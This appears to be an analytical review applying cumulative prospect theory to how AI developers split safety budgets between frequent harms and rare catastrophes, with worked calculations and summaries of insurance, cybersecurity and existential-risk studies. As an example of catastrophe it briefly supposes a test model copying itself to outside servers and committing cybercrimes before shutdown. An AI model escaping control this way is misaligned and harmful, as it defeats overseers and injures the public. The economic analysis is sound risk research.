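# Cumulative prospect theory and AI companies' spending against rare catastrophic failures

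## The question and the theory behind it

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is a mathematical description of how people choose between options whose results are uncertain. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1992, and it became the leading behavioural account of such choices. Its best-known claim is that people give too much weight to extreme, unlikely outcomes and too little to likely, middling ones. The evidence for that claim came from choices between lotteries for small sums of money. It is an open question whether the theory also applies to the safety budgets of companies that build advanced AI.

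Such a company has to divide its money, staff and computing power among making its models more powerful (capability work), preventing harms that are frequent and individually small, and preventing catastrophes that may never happen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two examples of small, frequent harms: a customer follows a chatbot's faulty advice, or a model reproduces someone's copyrighted text. Its example of a catastrophe is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout counts losses above $100 million as catastrophic. The frequent harms are "ordinary" only in frequency and scale, and they can still be grave. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) opens with seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis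 and encouraged suicide.

The hypothesis is that the people who set these budgets think like the participants in the lottery experiments. If so, they give rare catastrophes too much weight and spend more on preventing them than they should, partly at the expense of everyday harms. Nobody appears to have tested this on the budgets of AI companies, so any answer has to rely on evidence from related settings. Applying that evidence requires the exact theory, because the slogan "people overweight rare events" leaves out conditions that change the prediction.

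### Expected value

The usual standard of comparison is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that over the coming year a company faces a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs it $1 billion, a 60% chance of an ordinary incident that costs it $10 million, and a 39% chance of no loss. The catastrophe contributes $10 million to the expected loss (1% of $1 billion) and the ordinary incident $6 million. A manager who reasons by expected value would therefore pay up to $16 million to eliminate both risks, and would attribute 62.5% of the expected loss to the catastrophe.

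Economists often measure outcomes in utility instead of money, so that a loss can count for more when it leaves someone poor. For companies, measuring outcomes in money is a fair starting point because, as Trout notes, firms are typically risk-neutral.

### How cumulative prospect theory changes the sum

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, changed both halves of this calculation, the outcomes and the probabilities.

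Outcomes become gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, where expected utility theory looks at final wealth. For a loss, where x is a negative number, the felt value is

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β

The exponent β captures diminishing sensitivity, meaning each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. The median estimate in 1992 was 0.88, so a loss ten times as large feels about 7.6 times as bad, and a loss a hundred times as large about 58 times as bad. The multiplier λ captures loss aversion. Its median estimate was 2.25, so a loss weighs a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

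The theory's predictions depend heavily on the reference point, which the theory does not specify. An executive who treats the planned launch date as the status quo will feel a delay for safety testing as a loss, while one who never counted on that date will see it as a smaller gain. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of how people frame a decision before they evaluate it.

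For the probabilities, CPT uses a weighting function, w(p), which turns a stated probability into the weight it carries in a choice. The version for losses is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

If δ were 1, the function would return every probability unchanged. The 1992 median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69, which gives the curve an inverse-S shape. The curve lies above the true probability up to about 38% and below it after that.

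CPT is called "cumulative" because it applies w to cumulative probabilities rather than to each outcome's own probability. It ranks the losses from worst to mildest. The decision weight of a loss is w applied to the chance of an outcome at least as bad, minus w applied to the chance of a strictly worse one. For the company above, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Calculation | Decision weight |
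|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% | w(0.01) | 4.0% |
| Ordinary incident | 60% | w(0.61) − w(0.01) | 48.5% |
| No loss | 39% | 1 − w(0.61) | 47.5% |

The manager overweights the extreme outcome, giving the catastrophe four times its probability, and underweights the average one, giving the ordinary incident about a fifth less than its probability. With the value function added, the catastrophe makes up about 82% of the perceived loss, up from 62.5%, and the manager would accept a sure loss of about $32 million, twice the expected loss, to eliminate both risks. Loss aversion does not affect this figure, because λ multiplies every loss equally and cancels out. Most real prevention only reduces a probability rather than eliminating the risk, and the value of that reduction depends on the slope of w, not its height.

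Diminishing sensitivity has the opposite effect, though a weak one. With the 1992 median estimates, the loss from the catastrophe would have to be more than half a million times the loss from the ordinary incident before the curvature of v cancelled the extra weight that w gives the catastrophe relative to the incident. That ratio is hard to reach for a company with limited assets to lose, but not for someone who compares human extinction with a single lawsuit.

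Cumulative prospect theory ranks outcomes to correct a flaw in the original 1979 theory, which weighted each probability separately. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2019) illustrates the flaw by splitting an event in two. Put in terms of losses, suppose a company faces a 2% chance of losing $1 billion, then learns that in half of those cases it would lose only $999 million. Its position has improved slightly, but the original theory rates it as much worse, because two separate 1% chances carry a combined weight of 7.9%, against 6.2% for a single 2% chance. Cumulative prospect theory removes this anomaly by weighting cumulative probabilities and taking the differences, so the weights of the two halves always add up to the weight of the whole.

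With this repair, a small probability gets extra weight only when its outcome is at the extreme, which popular accounts of the theory tend to miss. If the company's probabilities stay the same but the costs are swapped, so that the 60% event is now the $1 billion loss and the 1% event is the $10 million loss, the weight of the 1% event falls from 4.0% to about 0.7%, which is less than its true probability. A rare AI incident of middling severity could therefore get too little attention under CPT. All of this assumes that people's weights depend on rank, and Bernheim and Sprenger found no sign of that in their experiment.

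A further difficulty, which may be the larger one for AI risk, is that a 1% catastrophe lies outside the range of probabilities, 5% to 95%, for which Tversky and Kahneman regarded their formula as a reasonably good fit. When they tested a few gambles at the 1% level, the median participant treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14. Both figures exceed the expected losses of $2 and $4, the second by much more. They warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. So an executive who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten thousand might spend heavily against it or ignore it, and the theory does not predict which.

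Tversky and Kahneman offered cumulative prospect theory as a description of how people choose. It gives no guidance on how people ought to choose, so calling a budget too large requires some other standard.

### Work that comes close to a test

A few studies have brought CPT, or something near it, to AI risk. They do not agree even on the direction of the bias.

Using cumulative prospect theory (CPT) does not guarantee the prediction people usually attach to it, and *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) is the clearest example. The paper applies CPT to how people misperceive rare events in AI safety, not to company budgets. Its formal definition bends the weighting curve for losses the opposite way from the 1992 estimate, so rare losses get too little weight and average ones too much. Applied to an AI company, this version would predict underspending on preventing catastrophes.

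Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also expects AI companies to take too little care. He cites the 1992 warning about very small probabilities, adds overconfidence and short-sightedness, and concludes that firms as well as individuals tend to neglect catastrophic risks. He says that older firms in industries that have already had a disaster do better, but that frontier AI developers are young firms with optimistic founders. His argument relies on research into other industries, but it is the closest application of CPT to AI developers, and it counts against the hypothesis.

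One piece of evidence on the other side comes from a simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026). A small simulated IT firm with no recent accidents around it buys 30 days of cover against a severe loss, and its stated reason is to "sleep better". The paper treats this purchase as consistent with overweighting unlikely losses. I would not rely on it for conclusions about prevention, because it is a single case, the buyer uses AI but does not develop it, and insurance pays out after a loss without making the loss less likely.

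The closest experiment with human participants looked at competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players' measured attitudes to risk did not predict how often they chose Unsafe, and raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make Unsafe choices more likely, although that result was less stable across the statistical models.

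This is a problem for any explanation that starts from individual psychology, but it does not refute CPT. The measure of risk attitude came from a standard task with even-odds gambles, which cannot show how someone weights a 1% chance. Even the lowest maximum risk, 10%, is far above the probability of a rare catastrophe.

### The size of the budget and its split

The hypothesis conflates how much a company spends on safety with how it divides that money between rare and ordinary harms. A company can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose it should spend $300 million, half of it on catastrophes, but it spends $100 million, with $70 million on catastrophes. Catastrophes then get too large a share of the budget, as CPT would suggest, but still less than half of the $150 million they should get.

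Loss aversion cannot move money from ordinary harms to rare ones, because it multiplies the losses from both by the same number. It could enlarge the whole safety budget if executives weigh the losses that safety work prevents against the gains from faster capability work. Probability weighting can affect both the size of the budget and how it is split between ordinary and rare harms.

People can also divide a budget badly without the distortions CPT describes. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) fixed the size of the budget and studied only its division. Their 2,072 participants played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. In the main task, they divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent catastrophes, aiming to survive all of them. The overall chance of survival is the product of the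 three separate chances, so the best plan can be counterintuitive. If the chances of surviving two of the catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% improves the overall chance more than raising the second to 80%. Participants spread the money more evenly than was optimal and gave too little to the catastrophes they were least likely to survive.

That mistake probably matters little for AI companies. Elga agreed in an online discussion that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. The habit of even shares is more interesting because, from outside, its result could look exactly like overweighting rare events. An executive who simply likes to give every team a similar share will overfund whichever kind of harm deserves less.

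### Two benchmarks for overspending

Whether safety spending is "too much" also depends on whose losses count. The private benchmark is the spending that is best for the company, calculated using undistorted probabilities and only the losses the company would bear. The social benchmark counts everyone's losses.

The private and social values of a safeguard can differ widely. For example, a catastrophe might do $500 billion of damage, while the company that caused it could lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. A new safeguard that lowers the probability of the catastrophe from 1.0% to 0.9% is then worth $50 million to the company and $500 million to society. If the company pays $200 million for it, the company has overspent by the private benchmark, but society still gains $300 million on net. If a bias towards rare events led to the purchase, the bias was beneficial to society.

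Limited assets are one source of the gap. Trout asked which AI firms could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many of the smaller start-ups could not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would put in more money. He concluded that bankruptcy is not the main distortion in the industry, which seems right for a loss of that size but would not hold for a much larger one.

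Shared risk is another source, even when no one goes bankrupt. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which firms' owners decide how much AI capacity to install while taking their shared risk as given. Each owner therefore ignores how much their own decision adds to that risk, so the private return to more capacity and the social return to a coordinated change have to be calculated separately and then compared.

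*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimates how high the social benchmark might be, starting from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios modelled, the justified figure is at least 1%, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. This is spending for a whole society, and no company would owe all of it. But a developer could spend many times its private optimum on reducing catastrophic risk and still leave most of that sum unspent.

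## What probability weighting implies for spending on prevention

The manager in the earlier example weights a 1% chance of catastrophe as if it were 4%, but will not necessarily spend four times too much on preventing it. Economists use "prevention" narrowly, to mean spending that lowers the probability of a loss. The manager perceives the benefit of that spending as the resulting drop in decision weight, which depends on how steeply the weighting curve rises between the new probability and the old one, rather than on the curve's height.

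*Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) repeats an example from Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 paper, a forced game of Russian roulette. Most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber revolver than to go from four bullets to three, although both lower the chance of death by 16.7 percentage points. On the 1992 curve for losses, removing the only bullet counts as a reduction of 23 points, and going from four to three counts as 11.

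The same curve gives very different values to equal cuts in a company's risk. Reducing a risk from 1% to zero counts as a cut of about 4.0 percentage points, from 2% to 1% as 2.3, and from 20% to 19% as 0.8. A manager who reasoned by expected value would pay the same for each cut. The table compares the height of the 1992 curve with its slope.

| True probability | Decision weight, as a multiple of the probability | Perceived value of a small cut, as a multiple of its true value |
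|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

At a probability of 20%, the manager overweights the risk but still undervalues reducing it. The same is true at every probability from about 10.5% to 38%, so finding that executives overweight a risk in that range would not be evidence that they overspend on preventing it.

The height of the weighting function matters for other kinds of safety spending. In *Prevention and Precaution*, Courbage, Peter and colleagues separate measures that make a loss less likely from measures that make it less severe. A system that cuts off a model's access to outside servers within minutes of an escape limits the damage, though it may not make the escape less likely. The manager multiplies that reduction in damage by the full decision weight. With a 10% risk, the manager would therefore overvalue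 limiting the damage by up to 70%, while valuing a small reduction in the probability about correctly.

### The rational twin

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a general model of prevention in *When Risk Perception Gets in the Way*. They wanted to explain why people do so little to protect their own health, but the model also covers purely financial losses. Emirmahmutoglu (2020), one of the five authors, gives the proofs in a thesis, *Misperceptions of Uncertainty and Their Applications to Prevention*.

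The model has two possible outcomes, a disaster or no disaster. Let e be the amount of prevention and p(e) the probability of disaster that remains, which falls as e rises. Let B(e) be the decision-maker's utility if the disaster happens and G(e) the utility if it does not. Both fall as e rises, because prevention is costly however things turn out. The decision-maker chooses e to maximise

w(p(e))·B(e) + (1 − w(p(e)))·G(e)

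The standard of comparison is a "rational twin", who has the same utility and the same options but uses p where the decision-maker uses w(p). The twin keeps adding prevention until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost:

−p′(e)·[G(e) − B(e)] = −[p·B′(e) + (1 − p)·G′(e)]

The left side is the fall in the probability of disaster multiplied by what the disaster would cost. The right side is the average cost of the extra unit across the two outcomes. The condition for the decision-maker who weights probabilities is

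−w′(p)·p′(e)·[G(e) − B(e)] = −[w(p)·B′(e) + (1 − w(p))·G′(e)]

The slope w′(p) multiplies the benefit of prevention. w(p) itself appears only in the cost, as the weight the decision-maker gives to paying for prevention and suffering the disaster anyway.

Often a unit of prevention costs the same whether or not the disaster happens, and then the height of the weighting curve doesn't matter. At the twin's chosen level, the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, so the biased decision-maker perceives a benefit of w′(p) times the cost. If the slope is above 1, more prevention looks worthwhile, and if it is below 1, the twin's level already looks excessive. The proof assumes that the biased decision-maker's objective is concave, so that it has a single peak. An inverse-S curve is steep at both ends and flat in the middle, so the model predicts too much prevention when the twin would leave the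 probability of disaster close to 0 or 1, and too little in between.

Emirmahmutoglu used other researchers' estimates of the curve to calculate where its flat stretch begins and ends. The stretch runs from about 8% to 84% on average across 30 countries, from 9% to 86% in a large, representative Dutch sample, and from 10.5% to 83.7% for the 1992 loss curve. The lower end, which matters most for rare disasters, ranges from under 2% to 26% across studies.

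These figures support the hypothesis about AI companies more than the paper's title suggests. A 1% chance of catastrophe lies on the steep part of almost every estimated curve, while a 60% chance of an ordinary incident lies on the flat part. If an executive's twin would leave the two risks at about those levels, the model predicts too much prevention of the catastrophe and too little of the ordinary incident. The prediction reverses for a developer whose twin would leave a 15% chance of catastrophe, so measuring the probabilities that developers believe is an important part of any test.

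The relevant probability is the one that remains after sensible precautions. A company might start with a 20% risk, well inside the flat part of the weighting curve, and have cheap ways to reduce it to 0.5%. Its twin would use them, so the question is whether the company would reduce the risk further.

The range of probabilities that leads to underprevention shifts if a dollar spent on safety matters more or less after a catastrophe than it would without one. A dollar matters more to a company that survives a catastrophe short of cash, which shifts the range towards smaller probabilities. It matters less to shareholders of a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt, because they would have lost the money anyway, and this shifts the range towards larger probabilities. Their position resembles Emirmahmutoglu's treatment of mortal risks, in which someone with little interest in leaving a bequest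 feels the cost of precautions mainly if they survive. For the 1992 curve, both shifts are small. The lower end of the range moves from 10.5% to about 8% if a dollar matters three times as much after the disaster, and to about 12% if it matters a third as much. A 1% risk remains in the range of overprevention in both cases.

The assumed shape of the curve matters far more. Some researchers prefer a neo-additive weighting function, which is a straight line with a jump at each end. For example, if w(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, a 1% risk carries a weight of 5.8%, even more than on the 1992 curve. But cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers its weight by only 0.4 percentage points, less than the true reduction of 0.5. Emirmahmutoglu shows that this kind of curve produces underprevention at every probability between 0 and 1. The prediction of overprevention for rare disasters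 comes from requiring the curve to be continuous, since a smooth curve that starts at zero has to rise steeply to get well above the true probability so soon. The 1992 data contain few choices at 1% or below, so they are weak evidence about which shape is right.

An AI company's executives would overvalue every reduction in a 1% risk if their probability weights followed the smooth curve, but only its complete elimination if the weights followed the straight line. Safeguards on a powerful model rarely eliminate a risk, whereas not building the model eliminates any risk from it. Executives with straight-line weights would therefore be too ready to cancel a project and too reluctant to pay for partial safeguards on one that goes ahead.

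We have little direct evidence on which is closer to the truth. *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity* summarises an experiment by Masuda and Lee, who found too little preventive effort and suggested probability weighting as a possible explanation.

### Adding diminishing sensitivity

The rational twin has the same utility function as the decision-maker, so comparing them isolates the effect of probability weighting. A company's private benchmark, its own expected losses in money, is stricter because diminishing sensitivity is also a departure from it.

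Suppose a company can pay a sure amount C to remove a probability p of losing L. It sees both as losses from the same reference point, so it is indifferent when C^β = w(p)·L^β. The most it will pay is therefore

C = L·w(p)^(1/β)

Loss aversion cancels out again. Newer estimates, pooled from many studies, put β at 0.71, compared with 0.88 in 1992, and give the weighting curve w(p) = 0.98p^0.68 / (0.98p^0.68 + (1 − p)^0.68). The curve is approximate because the pooled studies used different formulas. The table gives C as a multiple of the expected loss, so a figure above 1 means the company would overpay relative to the private benchmark.

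| Probability removed | 1992 estimates | Recent pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A 1% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $10 million. With the 1992 estimates, the company would pay about $25.5 million to eliminate the risk. With the recent ones, it would pay about $11.2 million, only slightly more than the expected loss. The company would stop overpaying once the probability reached about 25% with the 1992 estimates, or about 4% with the recent ones. The two weighting curves are similar at low probabilities, so most of the difference comes from β. A lower β shrinks the subjective value of a huge loss relative to that of the small, certain cost of avoiding it.

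The contrast is sharper when the safeguard only reduces the risk. Suppose it halves the 1% chance of losing $1 billion, reducing expected losses by $5 million. The company now compares its original position with one in which it has paid C and still has a 0.5% chance of losing the billion. With the 1992 estimates it would pay up to $8.4 million, about 1.7 times what the safeguard is worth. With the recent estimates it would pay no more than $2.8 million, a little over half what the safeguard is worth, even though it would slightly overpay to eliminate the risk.

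A loss curve with strong diminishing sensitivity is steepest near the reference point, so executives feel the first few million dollars of safety spending as a large loss. This discourages small improvements most. If executives judge each safeguard separately, as a new loss from the status quo, they could reject many modest measures even though the whole programme would be worth its cost.

The choice of estimates also affects how the company splits its budget. Suppose it can either eliminate the catastrophe or cut the 60% chance of a $10 million ordinary incident to 59%. In expected losses, eliminating the catastrophe is worth $10 million and the cut is worth $100,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. The ratio is about 340 to 1 under the 1992 estimates and about 150 to 1 under the recent ones. Both overvalue eliminating the catastrophe relative to the cut, but the recent estimates do so by a factor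 of only 1.5.

### The prevention puzzle and the choice of reference point

Economists struggled to predict how much people would spend on prevention long before they added probability weighting to their models. *The prevention puzzle* (Bleichrodt, 2022) reviews 50 years of work on a simple model from 1972 and finds that it gives policymakers surprisingly little guidance. In theory, a person who dislikes risk will not necessarily buy more prevention, even though they would buy more insurance.

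Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives an example that explains why. Someone with $200 has a 65% chance of losing $100 and can pay $30 to reduce that chance to 35%. The payment equals the fall in the expected loss, so average final wealth is $135 with or without it. The variance is also the same. But final wealth in the worst case falls from $100 to $70, because the person may pay for prevention and suffer the loss anyway. People who particularly dislike very bad outcomes, an attitude economists call prudence or downside risk aversion, will turn the offer down.

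Bleichrodt concludes that prudence, likelihood insensitivity and loss aversion seem to contribute to underprevention. Likelihood insensitivity means reacting too little to changes in probability, as people do on the flat part of the weighting curve. Prudence probably matters less for a large, risk-neutral company than for an individual, although an executive whose career depends on one product may not be risk-neutral.

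The effect of loss aversion depends on the reference point. In the calculations above, the reference point is a company that has spent nothing on prevention and suffered no disaster. Every outcome is then a loss, so loss aversion has no effect. Emirmahmutoglu also considers a pessimist who expects the disaster to happen despite every effort and therefore sees every other outcome as a gain. The qualitative results are the same, with slightly different numbers.

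A third possibility is that people compare what happens with what they expected, including the chance of disaster they had already accepted. Economists have a standard model of such expectations, due to Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. In it, loss aversion alone produces a weighting curve:

w(p) = p·(1 + η(λ − 1)(1 − p))

where η is the importance of feelings of gain and loss relative to the outcomes themselves. This curve is steeper than the true probability everywhere below 50%. If λ is 2 and η is 1, a small reduction in a 1% risk counts for almost twice its true value. Loss aversion would then encourage prevention of a rare catastrophe, contrary to its usual effect in Bleichrodt's review.

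Loss aversion could protect an AI company's established safety team without helping a new one. If executives already take the current safety budget for granted, they would see cutting it as a gain in money in exchange for a greater chance of a loss. That trade would look poor if losses weigh 2.25 times as much as equal gains (λ = 2.25). A proposal for new safety spending would not have the same advantage, because its cost would also feel like a loss.

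### Probabilities too small to notice

The smooth weighting curve becomes hard to believe at very low probabilities. With the 1992 estimates, a one-in-ten-thousand risk gets a weight about 17 times its probability, and a one-in-a-million risk gets about 72 times. The multiple grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Tversky and Kahneman's warning about neglect goes back to their 1979 paper, where they suggested that people simplify a choice before weighing it and can drop very unlikely events altogether in the process. They drew their weighting curve, which al-Nowaihi and Dhami reproduce, with gaps at both ends and did not specify what happens there. The 1992 theory replaced it with a continuous curve that cannot represent people ignoring very unlikely events.

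al-Nowaihi and Dhami argue that neglect is common enough for a theory of risk to have to explain it. One of their examples is running red lights, which they connect with about 260,000 accidents a year in the United States. According to the research they cite, a driver saves at most a minute. A driver who was neutral towards risk would wait at the light even if the only danger were a slight injury costing 0.9 days, before considering serious injury or death. Since overweighting a small chance of a crash would make the behaviour even harder to explain, they conclude that some drivers ignore the chance or seriously underweight it. Overconfident drivers might also run red lights, however, because they believe their own chance of a crash is lower than average. Executives could make that mistake about their own company without neglecting small probabilities in general.

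Composite prospect theory, the proposed remedy, keeps the overweighting of low probabilities but allows people to ignore extremely low ones. The paper proposing it also mentions evidence that people divide into two types. Some attend mainly to probability and disregard any loss whose probability falls below a threshold, while others focus on the size of the loss. If a company's leadership team includes both types, its executives could disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand catastrophe is negligible or overwhelming.

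If executives ignore any probability below 0.1%, they will overvalue a safeguard that reduces the risk of a catastrophe from 1% to just under 0.1%, because it seems to eliminate the risk. On the 1992 curve, which already overweights small probabilities, this reduction would ordinarily count as 3.1 percentage points of decision weight, but with the threshold it would count as 4.0. Further safeguards would then seem worthless, even though, for a loss large enough to threaten the whole of society, the expected harm from the remaining risk could still exceed all the company's ordinary harms.

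People do not always neglect rare events in laboratory experiments. In one reported by Emirmahmutoglu, participants could win or lose €300 depending on very unlikely events whose exact probabilities they did not know. They tended to overweight these events, more so when they could lose money, though about a third were close to neutral. But the experiment drew their attention to each event, whereas a manager has to notice a risk before giving it any weight.

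*A Black Swan Hypothesis* builds a formal theory of neglect for AI safety. It models the world as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and builds a second version to represent how a person perceives the world. The theory concerns events that have a small probability but that the person thinks are impossible, and whose consequences the person judges too favourably. It gives a lower bound on the error in the person's assessment of a plan. The bound depends on how badly the person misjudges rewards, how many such events there are and how likely they are.

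The paper also proves that distorted perception does not change the best choice in a one-step problem. This is consistent with prospect theory because each action in that problem has a known reward, and the distortion preserves the order of rewards. Distortion can, however, change the choice between a sure premium and a gamble. In the paper's insurance example, most people pay $15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is only $10. The paper shows that distorted probabilities alone can also lead to the wrong plan in a problem with three possible situations and two steps. It argues that the errors grow as decisions become longer and more complicated. Developing AI over several years is such a decision, but the paper contains no data on how developers perceive it.

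### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations assume that the company knows the probability of a catastrophe and how much a safeguard would reduce it. The company knows neither for advanced AI, a situation economists call ambiguity. Baillon and colleagues find that ambiguity makes underprevention worse.

In one version of their model, the decision-maker has a best estimate of the probability but is only partly confident in it, and divides the remaining confidence between two extremes, that the disaster is certain and that it is impossible. Suppose an executive has 70% confidence in the estimate. A safeguard that lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.5% then counts as a reduction of only 0.35 percentage points, because it doesn't affect the 30% assigned to the extremes. The executive may be very worried about a catastrophe and still see little point in the safeguard. This version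 is mathematically equivalent to a straight-line weighting curve, so it produces underprevention at every probability.

The evidence for smooth curves is less clear. In Emirmahmutoglu's analysis of an experiment that compared known and unknown probabilities, ambiguity widened the flat part of the weighting curve by 3.4 percentage points, as the model requires. Its lower end fell from 12.6% to 6.4% for gains, but rose from 15.1% to 17.9% when Emirmahmutoglu converted the curves to losses. That rise would leave more rare disasters in the range of overprevention. The converted figures are less direct evidence, but losses are the relevant case for a catastrophe.

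Other theories disagree even about whether disliking ambiguity raises or lowers spending on prevention. Peter describes a result by Arthur Snow in which people who dislike ambiguity more buy more prevention, and another by David Alary and colleagues that gives conditions for the opposite. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two reactions as one. A person can dislike not knowing the odds, which may be a reason to spend on safety, and also find it hard to tell one vague probability from another, which makes any particular safeguard seem less useful. Research that reduces uncertainty about how well safeguards work could therefore raise safety spending even if the estimated risk stayed the same.

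### Company spending on cybersecurity

The closest application to a company's safety budget comes from cybersecurity. *Contrasting the optimal resource allocation to cybersecurity and cyber insurance* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calculates what a firm would spend on security if its managers followed prospect theory, and compares this with what it would spend if they maximized expected utility. The hypothetical firm has wealth of 10,000 and would lose 1,000 in a successful attack. Spending on security reduces the probability of an attack, by an amount that depends on which of five "risk curves" is used. The firm can have full insurance, 80% cover or none.

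With no insurance, the prospect-theory firm spends 39% to 43% more on security under four of the five curves. With 80% cover, it spends 9% to 12% more under the same four, and with full cover, about 1% less. The uninsured case most closely resembles a catastrophe at an AI company, since a large enough loss would far exceed what Trout estimates commercial insurers could cover.

The results for the uninsured firm fit the model of Baillon and colleagues well. On one curve, the chance of an attack with no security spending is about 20%, which is in the flat part of the weighting function. But security is so cheap relative to the loss that the expected-utility firm spends enough to cut the chance to only about 0.3%, as implied by the paper's figures. The weighting function is very steep at that level, and the prospect-theory firm spends enough to cut the remaining chance by a further 84%.

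The slight underspending with full insurance arises because Joshi and colleagues weight the chance of an attack and the chance of no attack separately, as in the original 1979 prospect theory. The two weights add up to less than 1, even though a fully insured firm pays the same amount whether or not it is attacked. Under cumulative prospect theory, that guaranteed cost has a weight of exactly 1, so the firm would spend the same as under expected utility.

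The calculations also separate the effects of diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting. On the same curve, the uninsured expected-utility firm spends 13.9. Adding only diminishing sensitivity, with an exponent of 0.88, reduces this to 12.6, and adding probability weighting as well raises it to 20.0. With an exponent of 0.65, close to the recent pooled estimate, the firm spends 16.2 when both effects are included. It then overspends by 16% relative to the private benchmark, compared with 43% at an exponent of 0.88.

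These results don't show what real firms do, because Joshi and colleagues chose the risk curves themselves and assumed that managers have no interests separate from the firm's. They also found that the shape of the risk curve could remove or even reverse the overspending. On their fifth curve, the risk falls in steps, and between steps more spending achieves little until the firm can afford a different kind of technology. The uninsured firm then spends 25 under expected utility and also under prospect theory with the usual estimates, but with the exponent of 0.65 it stops one step earlier and spends 15. An AI developer could face a similar choice if its existing safeguards have stopped improving and the next real reduction in risk requires an expensive new method.

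## What expected-value and race models predict

The firm in the cybersecurity calculations bears all of its own loss and has no rivals. An AI developer could pass most of the damage from a catastrophe on to other people, and it may lose customers to a competitor while it waits for safety tests to finish. Either problem could lead a company with accurate beliefs to spend too little on safety. Probability weighting adds to the explanation only if it predicts something that these two problems do not.

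### What society should spend

Expected value recommends more spending when the risk is larger, when more would be lost, and when an extra dollar removes more of the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* combines these in a model of a person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of human extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

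s / (1 − s) = η·δ·v

where δ is the risk, v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180, all intended as cautious figures, s is about 1.8%.

The paper's main calculation replaces the guess about η with more explicit assumptions. It assumes that without safety spending, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. It counts only people alive today. Under these assumptions, a country like the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP on the problem every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

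The figure is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Doubling the initial risk to 2% raises the figure to 23.2%, less than double. In 10 million simulations with initial risks between 0 and 2% and wide ranges for the other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

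Spending nothing can be rational if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Under the main assumptions, it buys about $3 worth. If the initial risk were 0.1%, it would buy about 30 cents' worth, and a society that reasoned by expected value would accept the risk. Someone who weighted probabilities by the 1992 curve would not accept it, because the curve's slope at 0.1% is about 5.7, so the first dollar would seem to buy about $1.70 worth of safety.

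### What a company counts

A company's own calculation leaves out most of society's losses, for reasons Trout lists. The best known is limited liability, the cap on losses that, as described earlier, helps separate the private benchmark from the social one. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when its potential liabilities exceed its assets.

Limited liability distorts the choice of safeguard as well as the amount of spending. The company in the earlier example has $50 billion to lose in a $500 billion disaster. A system that limited the damage to $100 billion would save society $400 billion but save the owners nothing, because they lose the whole company either way. They would still gain from making the disaster less likely. CPT predicts the opposite distortion, with managers overvaluing such a system when the disaster is rare.

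A company that expects a government rescue counts its potential loss as even less than the value of its assets. It also pays the full up-front cost of its safety research, although rivals can use many of the results for free. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the company responsible would count only its own share of that damage.

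These gaps mostly concern catastrophes. Trout argues that market forces reinforce the law when a product harms the people who buy it, because customers can leave, but the victims of a catastrophe may never have been customers.

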